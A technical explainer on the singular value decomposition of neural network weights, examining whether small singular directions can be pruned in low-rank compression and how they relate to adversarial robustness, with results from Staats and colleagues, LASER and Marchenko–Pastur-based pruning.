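# Small singular directions of neural network weights in pruning and adversarial robustness

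## Singular values, low-rank compression and adversarial perturbations

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying vectors by matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the network's internal representation of a word, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers (the weight matrix), and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and the directions it stretches least are its small singular directions. Engineers who want a smaller or faster model often delete these directions, assuming that they matter little because the matrix barely amplifies them. Researchers who study adversarial perturbations, which are small deliberate changes to an input that make a model fail, have asked whether these changes lie along the same directions.

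### A weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces

Without its non-linear function, a layer computes y = Wx, where the input x has n numbers, the output y has m, and W has m rows and n columns. The singular value decomposition factors any such matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns vᵢ of V and uᵢ of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the input and output spaces, respectively. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying an input by W scales the input's component along each vᵢ by σᵢ and points the result along uᵢ. The vᵢ are the singular directions (in full, the right singular vectors), and σᵢ is the gain along vᵢ.

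Multiplying out the factors gives W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. *A Comprehensive Survey of Compression Algorithms for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to explain low-rank compression. Each term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix, so it maps every input onto the line along uᵢ. The rank of W is the number of terms with a nonzero singular value.

Take the matrix with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). Its singular directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2 to bring it to length one. The input (1, 1) comes out as (10, 10), ten times as long, and (1, −1) comes out as (2, −2), twice as long, so the singular values are 10 and 2. The two rank-one pieces are the matrix with rows (5, 5) and (5, 5) and the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Add them and the original comes back. Truncation means setting the 2 to zero, which leaves only the matrix of fives. (The output directions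 here coincide with the input directions because the example is symmetric. In a trained network they generally differ, and the two spaces often have different dimensions.)

*On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition* (Stewart, 1993) traces the decomposition to Eugenio Beltrami, who published it in 1873, and Camille Jordan, who found it independently a year later. Erhard Schmidt, working on integral equations, showed in 1907 that it also gives the best low-rank approximations.

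### The Eckart–Young theorem

The version for matrices came from psychology, where the question was whether a few underlying factors could account for many people's scores on a battery of tests. In *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, Eckart and Young (1936) showed how to find the matrix of rank r closest to a given matrix, where the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Their method is to compute the singular value decomposition, set all but the r largest singular values to zero, and multiply the factors back together. No other matrix of rank r is closer, and the squared error equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

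In the small example, the truncated matrix differs from the original by 1 in each of its four entries, so the squared error is 4, the square of the discarded singular value, 2. The squared entries of the original add up to 104, so by this measure truncation removed less than 4 per cent of the matrix.

But the measure depends only on the matrix, whose entries Eckart and Young gave "equal weight", and not on the inputs. For the input (5, 3), the original matrix outputs (42, 38) and the truncated matrix outputs (40, 40). The error is only about 5 per cent of the output's length, but if the next step of the network depends on which number is larger, that information is lost. For (3, 3) there is no error at all, while for (3, −3) the output should be (6, −6) but is (0, 0). The theorem holds in all these cases, but it can't be used to predict which of these inputs the network will receive.

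For any input, truncation changes a layer's output by at most the largest discarded singular value times the norm of the input. This bound can be large if the input's norm is large, and it covers only a single layer, so later layers can enlarge the error. *SigmaScale* (2026), a compression method for language models, attributes the poor performance of plain truncation on network weights partly to outliers in the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. If one coordinate of the input is a hundred times larger than the rest, the error that truncation left in the corresponding column of the matrix counts a hundred times as much in the output. In *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization* (2022), Hsu, Hua and colleagues argue more generally that closeness to the original matrix was never the goal, and that the task may depend on parameters that truncation reconstructs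 badly.

### What a low-rank layer costs to store

Truncation by itself saves no memory, because the truncated matrix has as many entries as the original. The saving comes from storing it as two thin factors. In practice, this means replacing one linear layer with two. The first maps the n inputs to r intermediate numbers, and the second maps those to the m outputs. Together they hold r(m + n) numbers, compared with mn for the original.

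Storing an m by n matrix as two rank-r factors saves space only when r < mn/(m + n). *LRCC* (2026), another compression method, gives the same condition for reducing computation. For a square matrix, this threshold is half the full rank, as *SkipCat* (2025) points out. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, an ordinary size in a language model, holds 16.8 million numbers, and its factors at rank 2048 hold just as many. At rank 512, the example in *AA-SVD* (2026), the factors hold 4.2 million, a quarter of the original. The threshold is a larger fraction of the full rank for oblong matrices, so a 4096 by 16,384 matrix takes less space at rank 3276 or below.

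To shrink a 4096 × 4096 matrix by a fifth, low-rank factorization has to reduce its rank to 1638, which deletes 60 per cent of its singular directions. Halving the storage deletes three quarters. The phrase "removing the small singular values" tends to hide the fact that compression on this scale deletes directions from the middle of the spectrum as well as those with near-zero values. An experiment that zeroes the bottom 5 per cent can be informative about those directions, but it saves no storage, and a good result doesn't show that the larger cut would also work.

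### Three different things called "low variance"

Minor or low-variance directions come up in papers on both compression and robustness, and much confusion about them comes from treating three separate measurements as one.

A small singular value is a property of the weights alone. Anyone with the model file can compute it without a single input.

Measuring the variance of a layer's activations requires data. One runs a sample of text or images through the network, collects the vectors that arrive at the layer, and computes their covariance matrix, which records how their coordinates vary together and gives their spread along each direction. Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, report that in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the features (their word for activations) are low-rank but the weights are not. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training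 and Adaptation* (2025) repeats this finding, citing them. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) says only that the weights may lack low-rank structure at some layers, where truncation then does severe damage. Park and colleagues, however, justify truncation on the grounds that a few singular values dominate the rest in language models' weight matrices. Both descriptions could be right about different layers. For any particular model, computing the singular values settles the question in minutes.

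Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies, ordered from most variation to least. They are a property of the raw input data. For photographs, the leading components are broad patterns of light and dark, because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, and the low-ranked ones are fine pixel-to-pixel texture. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) uses these components, and no weight matrix, to examine an image. The method expresses the image as a set of coefficients, one per component, and divides each by the typical spread along that component, so that even a tiny amount of a rare pattern shows up.

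In a fully connected first layer, the inputs are the raw data, so the variance of the activations is the variance of the data. In deeper layers the two need not match. Gain is distinct from variance at every depth, and can be small where variance is large. Suppose the inputs to the small example vary independently along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with standard deviations of 1 and 10 respectively. The outputs then have a standard deviation of 10 along the large-gain direction and 20 along the small-gain direction. Dropping the smaller singular value would discard 80 per cent of the output variance, which is why many compression methods weight the error by the variance of the data. Likewise, one cannot infer the gain of any weight matrix along some direction from the fact that photographs hardly vary along it.

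### Adversarial perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change r that makes a classifier give the altered image x + r a wrong label of the attacker's choice, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Their results on handwritten digits show how much the direction of a perturbation matters. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly.

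Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix the set of allowed perturbations in advance and let the attacker search it for the one that maximizes the model's loss. The limit on perturbation size, or attack budget, is usually written ε. Robust accuracy is accuracy under such an attack, and the accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The standard search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss, then moves the input back within the budget if the step took it outside. This search can miss the worst perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

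The size of a perturbation is commonly measured by its L2 norm, which is its ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares), or by its L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) formally defines both. An L2 budget allows the same maximum length in every direction, whereas under an L∞ budget the maximum length depends on the direction. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3072 numbers between 0 and 1. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, a perturbation confined to one number can have an L2 length of only 0.03, while one spread evenly over all of them can reach 1.74. If attacks under an L∞ budget seem to favour certain singular directions, this difference in maximum length may be part of the reason.

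### The spectral norm and the Lipschitz constant

A perturbation of L2 length ε can change a matrix's output by at most σ₁ε, where σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm (10 in the small example). For L∞ budgets, the corresponding norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) explains.

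A function has Lipschitz bound K if the distance between two outputs is never more than K times the distance between the two inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such K. For a matrix under the L2 norm, this constant is the spectral norm. For ReLU, a common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1. When a network applies its layers in sequence, the product of their constants is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

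An upper bound on a network's local Lipschitz constant can certify that small perturbations won't change a prediction. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) shows that no perturbation of size ε can change the predicted class if εL < δ/√2, where δ is the gap between the two highest class scores and L is the Lipschitz constant over inputs within ε of the original. For example, if the gap is 2 and the Lipschitz constant is 10, no perturbation smaller than 0.14 can change the predicted class.

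The guarantee is rarely this strong for real networks. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds of between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of the image classifier AlexNet. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, even without the normalisation layers. With the same gap of 2, this guarantees an unchanged classification only for perturbations smaller than two millionths, which is too small to be useful. A large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, as Szegedy and colleagues noted, because it multiplies worst cases that may never occur together. Transformers are even harder to bound because standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture to give it one. Their language model matched the accuracy of an ordinary baseline only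 when the bound reached 10²⁶⁴, though its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

Truncating the small singular values of each weight matrix leaves its largest singular value unchanged, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is also unchanged. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect low-rank compression to make a network more or less robust, and its effect has to be tested experimentally.

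### The weight matrices of a transformer

A transformer alternates between attention blocks, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Both operate on vectors of a fixed width d, for instance 4096. Compression papers refer to the weight matrices in these blocks by name, and the effects of truncation differ between matrices.

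| Matrix | What it does | Usual shape (outputs by inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key | Produce the vectors whose match decides how much one token draws on another | d by d |
| Value | Produces the content that passes between tokens | d by d |
| Attention output | Mixes the results of the attention heads back into the token's vector | d by d |
| Up | Widens the vector inside the feed-forward block | about 4d by d |
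| Gate | Produces factors that scale the widened vector, entry by entry | same as up |
| Down | Returns the widened vector to width d | d by about 4d |
| Unembedding | Turns the final vector into one score (logit) per token in the vocabulary | vocabulary size by d |

Older transformers have no gate matrix, and gated ones often use a widening factor below 4. In many recent models, several attention heads share keys and values, which makes the key and value matrices smaller. The query, key and value matrices are stacks of narrower matrices, one per attention head, and decomposing the whole stack gives different singular directions from decomposing each head separately. A claim about "the small singular directions of the query matrix" should therefore specify which decomposition was used.

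### The decision

Compressing a model to fit a memory limit requires choosing how many directions to delete from each of these matrices and whether to rank them by gain alone or by a measure that takes the data into account. The Eckart–Young theorem settles these choices only if the goal is to approximate the matrix's entries. For any other goal, the compressed model itself has to be tested. Compression papers usually report accuracy on ordinary inputs, which doesn't show whether the model has kept its robust accuracy at a stated budget against a competent attack, or whether a language model still refuses the harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Deleting a direction that ordinary test inputs hardly ever use can leave measured accuracy unchanged even if other behavior depended on that direction.

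## Checking whether the small singular values can be removed

Anyone with a copy of a model can test its small singular directions in three ways. The fastest test compares the singular values with those of a random matrix and needs only the weights. The second uses a sample of data to check whether the singular directions match the directions in which the layer's inputs vary. The third deletes part of the spectrum and runs the model, which is the slowest test but the most informative. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied all three to language models and found learned structure among both the small and the large singular values.

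### Comparing the spectrum with a random matrix

Training starts from random weights, so a trained matrix whose singular values still look random may have learned little. In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out which singular values to expect from a large matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let m be the smaller dimension of the matrix, n the larger one, and σ̃ = σ√n. The Marchenko–Pastur law puts nearly all the singular values between a lower and an upper edge:

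σ̃(1 − √(m/n)) and σ̃(1 + √(m/n)).

For a square matrix, m/n is 1 and the edges are 0 and 2σ̃. The singular values are densest near zero, and about 13 per cent of them are less than a tenth of the largest. A 4096 by 4096 query matrix therefore has about 520 singular values this small before training begins. Since chance alone produces small singular values in a square matrix, finding them does not show whether the model uses them.

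For the up and down matrices of a transformer, m/n is usually about 1/4, which puts the edges at about 0.5σ̃ and 1.5σ̃. The smallest singular value of the random matrix is then about a third of the largest, so a singular value close to zero in a trained up matrix is a result of training. For example, with entries of standard deviation 0.02, the random 4096 by 16,384 matrix has singular values from about 1.28 to 3.84, while those of the random 4096 by 4096 matrix range from about 0 to 2.56.

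Calculating these edges for a trained matrix requires an estimate of σ. Staats and colleagues used the standard deviation of all the entries, partly because training had shrunk some of Llama's matrices substantially. This estimate is too high because it includes learned structure as well as noise. If a few large singular values account for 30 per cent of the sum of squared entries, the estimate of σ is 20 per cent too high, and the lower edge for m/n = 1/4 moves from 0.5σ̃ to 0.6σ̃. Random singular values between 0.5σ̃ and 0.6σ̃ would then look like outliers. Fitting the law to the middle of the spectrum avoids most of this bias.

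Their models were Google's early language model BERT, the 410-million-parameter version of EleutherAI's Pythia, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In all three, the query matrices had many singular values above the upper edge, while the attention output matrices stayed close to the random prediction. The number of large outliers also varied with depth. In Pythia, the value matrix of block 20 had far more of them than that of block 2. At the small end, the up matrix in block 10 of BERT and several of the non-square matrices in Pythia and Llama had singular values below the lower edge.

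A square matrix can't have an outlier below the lower edge, because that edge is zero and no singular value is negative. Finding none therefore doesn't show that the small singular values can be removed.

### What a random-looking spectrum can hide

Even where the test applies, a weight matrix can agree with the Marchenko–Pastur law and still contain learned signal. *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) shows that when a low-rank signal is added to a random matrix, each component of the signal produces an outlying singular value only if its strength exceeds a threshold. Weaker components barely change the extreme singular values. The threshold is σ̃(m/n)^¼, which for a square matrix is σ̃, half the largest singular value that the noise produces by itself. A network could therefore learn a component of strength 0.9σ̃ in a square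 weight matrix, and it would not be detectable from the matrix's spectrum.

That analysis assumes that the number of signal components stays fixed as the matrix grows, which seems a poor description of a language model. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) lets the number of components grow in proportion to the matrix size and obtains the density of singular values from a quartic equation.

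An experiment by Staats and colleagues also gives reason for caution. They trained a small fully connected network in two ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training reached 53 per cent accuracy. "Lazy" training, which magnifies the network's output so that tiny weight changes can fit the data, reached 44 per cent and left the weights near their random starting values. Deleting the smallest 20 per cent of the singular values in the hidden layers had a negligible effect on the ordinary network but significantly reduced the accuracy of the lazy one, whose spectrum looked more random.

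They then froze the first two layers of another network at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. When they zeroed singular values in the two frozen layers until 80 per cent of the total was gone, the network's accuracy fell to chance. The same cut in a fully trained network lowered accuracy from 53.5 to 50 per cent. The later layers had evidently learned to rely on fine details of the random layers' output, so the random layers mattered even though they had not been trained.

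### Matching singular directions to the data

The next test uses the covariance matrix of a layer's inputs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along one of them. Staats and colleagues took each singular direction vₖ of the weight matrix and recorded its largest dot product with any eigenvector fⱼ:

Oₖ = maxⱼ (vₖ · fⱼ).

An overlap of 1 means that the singular direction is one of the eigenvectors. An overlap of 0.5 means that a quarter of its squared length lies along a single eigenvector. A random direction would reach about 0.12 by chance in BERT's 768 dimensions and about 0.06 in Llama's 4096.

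In the up matrix of BERT's block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between, where the singular values agreed with the Marchenko–Pastur law. The bias in σ described above could misplace the lower edge and create spurious outliers, but it couldn't make those outliers align with the data.

The small-end results for block 10 of the two larger models differ by matrix:

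| Matrix | Pythia 410M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | no small-end structure | no small-end structure |
| Key, value | no small-end structure | below the lower edge, with overlap |
| Attention output | no small-end structure | no small-end structure |
| Gate | (has none) | below the lower edge, with overlap |
| Up | below the lower edge, with overlap | below the lower edge, with overlap |
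| Down | below the lower edge, with overlap | minimal overlap |

Several attention heads share Llama's key and value matrices, which makes these matrices non-square and allows them to have singular values below the lower edge. Staats and colleagues suspect that some of the down matrix's weights are redundant because the matrix follows a gated unit, but they did not test this.

The table doesn't hold at every depth. In block 5 of Llama, the smallest singular directions overlapped with the data in every matrix except the attention output. This included the square query matrix, where the spectrum alone could not have revealed the overlap. In block 15 of Pythia, the down matrix no longer had this overlap. Someone planning to truncate a model should therefore check every matrix type in every block.

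Pythia's checkpoints also show when the overlap appears. There was none at the start of training. After 1000 gradient updates, the large singular directions of every matrix type in block 10 already overlapped with the data, though the attention output matrix later lost most of this overlap. The small directions of the up and down matrices gained overlap only in the later part of the 143,000 updates, more strongly in the up matrix.

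### How a small gain can carry more than a larger one

When a singular value falls below the lower edge and its singular direction overlaps strongly with an eigenvector, training may have suppressed a direction that is of no use to the layer, or it may have settled on a small but necessary gain. Deleting the direction does harm only in the second case.

In their earlier account, Staats and colleagues argued that all the singular values of a non-square matrix start well above zero, so lowering one changes the weight of its direction relative to the rest. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* (NeurIPS 2025) adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how directions with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones.

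The effect can appear when a single linear layer learns to imitate a target matrix by gradient descent on squared error. After training time t, the error along an eigenvector with variance λ is exp(−λt) times its initial value. The layer therefore learns high-variance directions quickly and keeps its random initial weights along low-variance directions for a long time. Suppose the starting gains lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the target has a gain of 0.1 along one direction whose variance is 1000 times that of any other.

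The layer soon learns the target gain of 0.1. This is now its smallest singular value, and the corresponding direction is the only one that holds anything learned. Deleting that direction removes 0.1² × 1000 = 10 units of output variance, while deleting a typical random direction, which has ten times the gain, removes about 1. If the target gain had been zero, the deletion would have removed no output variance.

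The example needs very unequal variances, which transformers probably have, since Yu and Wu found that transformer activations, unlike the weights, are close to low rank. We can also directly calculate the output variance lost by deleting vₖ. It is σₖ² times the variance of the inputs along vₖ, and the first two tests already give both numbers. We have to run the edited model to find out how this loss affects later layers.

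### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

Staats and colleagues ranked the singular values of each Pythia matrix from largest to smallest and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles. They zeroed one decile of one matrix type, such as the query matrices, in every block at once and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With six matrix types and ten deciles, the test takes 60 evaluation runs.

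Deleting the largest decile of singular values did the most damage in every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily as the deleted values got smaller, as low-rank compression assumes. The attention output matrices were fairly insensitive to the deletion of any decile. In the up and down matrices, however, deleting the smallest decile raised perplexity more than deleting deciles from the middle. The abstract of the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* states the general result more strongly, saying that zeroing the values that depart from the random prediction raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk.

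In the up and down matrices, ordinary truncation therefore starts by removing directions that matter more than many of those it keeps. Removing directions with mid-sized singular values first would do less harm per direction. This result comes from a 410-million-parameter model, and the size of the effect in a current frontier-scale model is unknown. The code is public in the archive for *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025), and the test is simple to repeat on any open-weight model.

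Anyone who repeats this experiment should also remove the deciles cumulatively, deleting the smallest decile of singular values, then the smallest two, and so on. Removing one decile at a time can't show whether each of two deciles can compensate for the loss of the other, in which case deleting both does more damage than the separate results suggest. It also doesn't test the larger cuts needed to save storage.

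### LASER: better answers after deleting most of a matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) had reported an apparently opposite result in *The Truth is in There*. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), replaces a chosen weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, without further training, and often made language models answer questions more accurately.

A LASER edit has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the maximum rank to keep. The method tries many combinations, scores each on a validation set, and keeps the best. Sharma and colleagues first searched all the attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using CounterFact, a set of factual questions such as a named person's mother tongue. Severe cuts to the rank of attention matrices did little harm but also brought little improvement. Cutting the feed-forward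 matrices made results worse in early layers and better in later ones, from about layer 20 of 27. For the other experiments, they searched only the feed-forward matrices, using a fifth of each dataset to choose the edit and the rest to measure its accuracy.

| Dataset (accuracy in per cent, before → after) | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
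| HotPotQA | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Bios Gender | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Bios Profession | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| BigBench Epistemic Reasoning | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |
| BigBench WikidataQA | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |

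Editing several layers, chosen greedily from the last layer backwards, raised GPT-J's CounterFact score further, to 29.2 per cent. Most of the facts the model recovered appear rarely in its training data, which Sharma and colleagues could check because that data is public.

They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the small components of the matrix. On questions the model answered correctly only after LASER, the small components produced either common words such as "the" and "of" or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They hypothesize that the large and small components produce different answers, and that combining them yields a common word. Deleting the small components would then leave the better answer.

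The gains are real, but they don't show that the deleted components were useless. GPT-J became slightly worse at what it was trained to do. Its perplexity on its own training data rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after cuts to the matrices that feed into the feed-forward block, and to 4.9 after cuts to those that lead out of it. On Bios Gender, where the model has to infer a person's gender from a short biography, accuracy rose by almost 27 points, but the loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20. The search also picks a different edit for each dataset, and the table doesn't show whether an edit that helps with one kind of question hurts on others.

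### Removal before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues suggested that small singular values may become important during fine-tuning, which would reconcile LASER with evidence that these values matter. Hsu and colleagues, who weight a factorization by each parameter's effect on the loss, fine-tuned their models before compressing them and found that small values were important. Sharma and colleagues, who introduced LASER, did no fine-tuning and found that removing small values could help.

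*Small Singular Values Matter* tested the effect of removing singular values from BERT before and after fine-tuning it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each test deleted one decile of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings. Deleting the smallest decile before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the spread of five random seeds, but deleting it after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. Deleting the largest decile reduced accuracy in both cases, and brought it down to near random guessing when done after fine-tuning. According to the final version of the paper, the smallest decile can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning.

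It is sound practice to truncate before fine-tuning, or to fine-tune again after truncating. However, the experiment is not enough to explain the conflict with LASER.

The order of cutting and fine-tuning affects more than whether the small values have become important, because only a model fine-tuned after the cut has a chance to repair the damage. Full recovery on BoolQ shows that training can replace what the deleted directions did for that task, not that they did nothing beforehand. The Pythia experiment suggests that they did something, because Pythia had no task-specific fine-tuning and deleting the smallest decile of singular values from its up and down matrices still raised perplexity.

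LASER's edits often removed over 90 per cent of the components of one late feed-forward matrix, including most of the bulk as well as the small end, whereas the BoolQ experiment removed 10 per cent from nearly every matrix in the model. Sharma and colleagues also selected their edits for accuracy on a particular dataset, while Staats and colleagues made no selection. The two papers agree on perplexity, which deletion made worse in both GPT-J and Pythia. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing the gain in question answering from selected edits with the average harm from deleting components across the model.

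Two cleaner tests could show whether fine-tuning works through the small directions. One is to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and compute the share of the squared difference that lies in the bottom decile of the original singular directions. In a square matrix, a change spread evenly across directions would put 10 per cent there. The other is to reset the bottom decile to its state before fine-tuning instead of zeroing it. If accuracy collapses when the decile is zeroed but not when it is reset, what the model needed from those directions was already there after pretraining.

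How much these directions matter may also depend on how long fine-tuning lasts. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small project on DistilBERT, reports that they are critical early in fine-tuning and matter less later. In the earlier version of their paper, Staats and colleagues conjectured that truncation could erase safety training, but BoolQ doesn't test that, and the abstract of the final version omits the conjecture.

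### Using the random prediction as a cut-off

Several compression methods treat every singular value below the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law as noise and delete it. This rule is attractive because it needs no data and sets a separate rank for each matrix. These methods assume that a trained matrix is the sum of a low-rank signal and independent random noise.

*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two ways of estimating the noise level. Bulk eigenvalue matching fits the Marchenko–Pastur law to the middle 60 per cent of the singular values, then raises the law's upper edge slightly because the largest singular value of a finite random matrix fluctuates. Gaussian broadening smooths the observed singular values into a continuous curve and finds the closest Marchenko–Pastur curve.

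To judge the cut-offs, they estimated how closely each retained singular vector matches the true signal. Noise tilts the singular vectors, especially those whose singular values are just above the edge. They simulated matrices with a known signal 3 or 2 times as strong as the noise scale. The squared cosines between the true and observed vectors were 0.94 and 0.86 respectively, almost exactly what the theoretical formula predicts. For a whole matrix, they averaged the squared cosines over the retained directions, giving more weight to those further above the edge.

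On small image classifiers, the choice of estimator made little difference. For the first layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, one estimator kept 226 of 1024 singular values and the other kept 260, with similarity scores of 0.969 and 0.971. As the number of retained values varied, the correlation between the score and test accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.93. Applying either estimator's threshold to every layer of LeNet, a small convolutional network, gave 76.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Picking the higher-scoring estimator for each layer gave 76.4 per cent accuracy at a compression of 69.2 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent accuracy at a compression of 32.0 per cent for an algorithm that learns the rank of each layer.

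These results support the rule for small networks trained by plain stochastic gradient descent. The networks were chosen because earlier tests had ruled out the heavy-tailed spectra common in larger networks, but even here the rule sometimes failed. In an experiment on batch size, Nishikawa and colleagues deleted the singular values inside the random range from a classifier of handwritten digits, and accuracy fell from 98.3 to 94.2 per cent, more than tripling the number of errors.

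The rule has a more basic problem in transformers. It keeps only the singular values above the upper edge, so it deletes any below the lower edge along with the bulk, even though those also depart from the random prediction. In Pythia's up and down matrices, removing these values did more damage than removing the middle ones. A rule that deleted only the values between the edges would fit the evidence from Staats and colleagues better, but it would still rely on the doubtful assumption that values that look random do nothing.

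In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025) tried removing small singular values from vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to image patches. In their base model, an average of 88.55 per cent of each matrix's singular values lay below the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, so in theory these values were noise. But removing small singular values reduced the network's performance so much that the researchers dropped this step from the method.

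The paper instead uses a milder method, which zeroes small entries within the singular vectors and small individual weights, and uses the fit to the Marchenko–Pastur law to decide which layers to prune hardest in the early rounds. Removing 30 per cent of the base model's parameters this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 points, from 85.1 per cent, and one pass of fine-tuning reduced the drop to 0.6 points. A larger model lost 0.8 points from the same cut and recovered all of it after one pass. These are good results for pruning, but they are not evidence that the small singular values can be deleted, since the method doesn't delete any.

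Berlyand and colleagues also prove a guarantee for removing noise. They take a network with three weight layers whose middle matrix is the sum of a signal S and a random N by N matrix R. For an input s, removing R changes each output score by at most

a = ‖W₃‖₁ ‖W₁s‖₂ / N^(3/8)

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−N^¼/2). Here ‖W₃‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of the last matrix, and ‖W₁s‖₂ is the length of the first layer's output. For N = 4096 the probability is at least 96 per cent, and the denominator is about 23. A guarantee about classification follows from the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. Each of the two can move by at most a, so if the margin exceeds 2a, the predicted class stays the same.

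The reasoning is that a random matrix independent of the input spreads its effect thinly over thousands of coordinates, and the contributions mostly cancel. But the theorem requires R to be independent Gaussian noise and the signal to have a fixed low rank, with every component strong enough to stand out. One cannot confirm either condition from a trained matrix, because the weights depend on the data and the bulk can contain a weak signal. In the base vision transformer, the error of the Marchenko–Pastur fit was about 1 per cent in some layers and over 50 per cent in others. The theorem also concerns subtracting R itself, whereas truncation keeps large components that contain noise and deletes small ones that may contain signal.

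Another of their theorems is hard to reconcile with the pruning rule. It states that, under similar assumptions and with a penalty on large weights, the random part of the matrix vanishes as training approaches a minimum of the loss. In a network trained to that point, the singular values still below the edge would not be leftover noise.

### Keeping only the top half

The results in Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), seem to support truncation. Yunis removed the smaller half of the singular values from every layer except the last in four kinds of network: a VGG image classifier, a UNet image generator, an LSTM speech recogniser and a transformer language model. In all four, the training and validation losses stayed close to those of the full model. Yunis also tried removing the larger half instead, and concluded from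 the comparison that the top singular directions give a good approximation to what the network computes.

This is compatible with the decile experiments. Staats and colleagues found that the largest singular values mattered most in every matrix type they tested, so anyone who can keep only half of a spectrum should normally keep the largest values. Their finding about the small singular values only compares the bottom tenth with the tenths just above it, and removing the smaller half of the spectrum deletes all of these tenths together.

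How close a truncated model must stay to the original also depends on its use. LASER raised GPT-J's perplexity by only 0.2, which would be hard to see on a plot of training curves, but changed its answers to thousands of factual questions. A small change in average loss can hide large changes on a minority of inputs, and Yunis measured only the average. The models were also small, and they were evaluated on the tasks they had been trained for, without fine-tuning on a different task. The BoolQ evidence suggests that the same cut is most likely to harm a fine-tuned model.

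Yunis left out the final layer because in some tasks its rank is already so low that further pruning distorts the results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that truncating a language model's unembedding is safe. For the square matrices, the experiment stops at the point where compression would begin to save storage.

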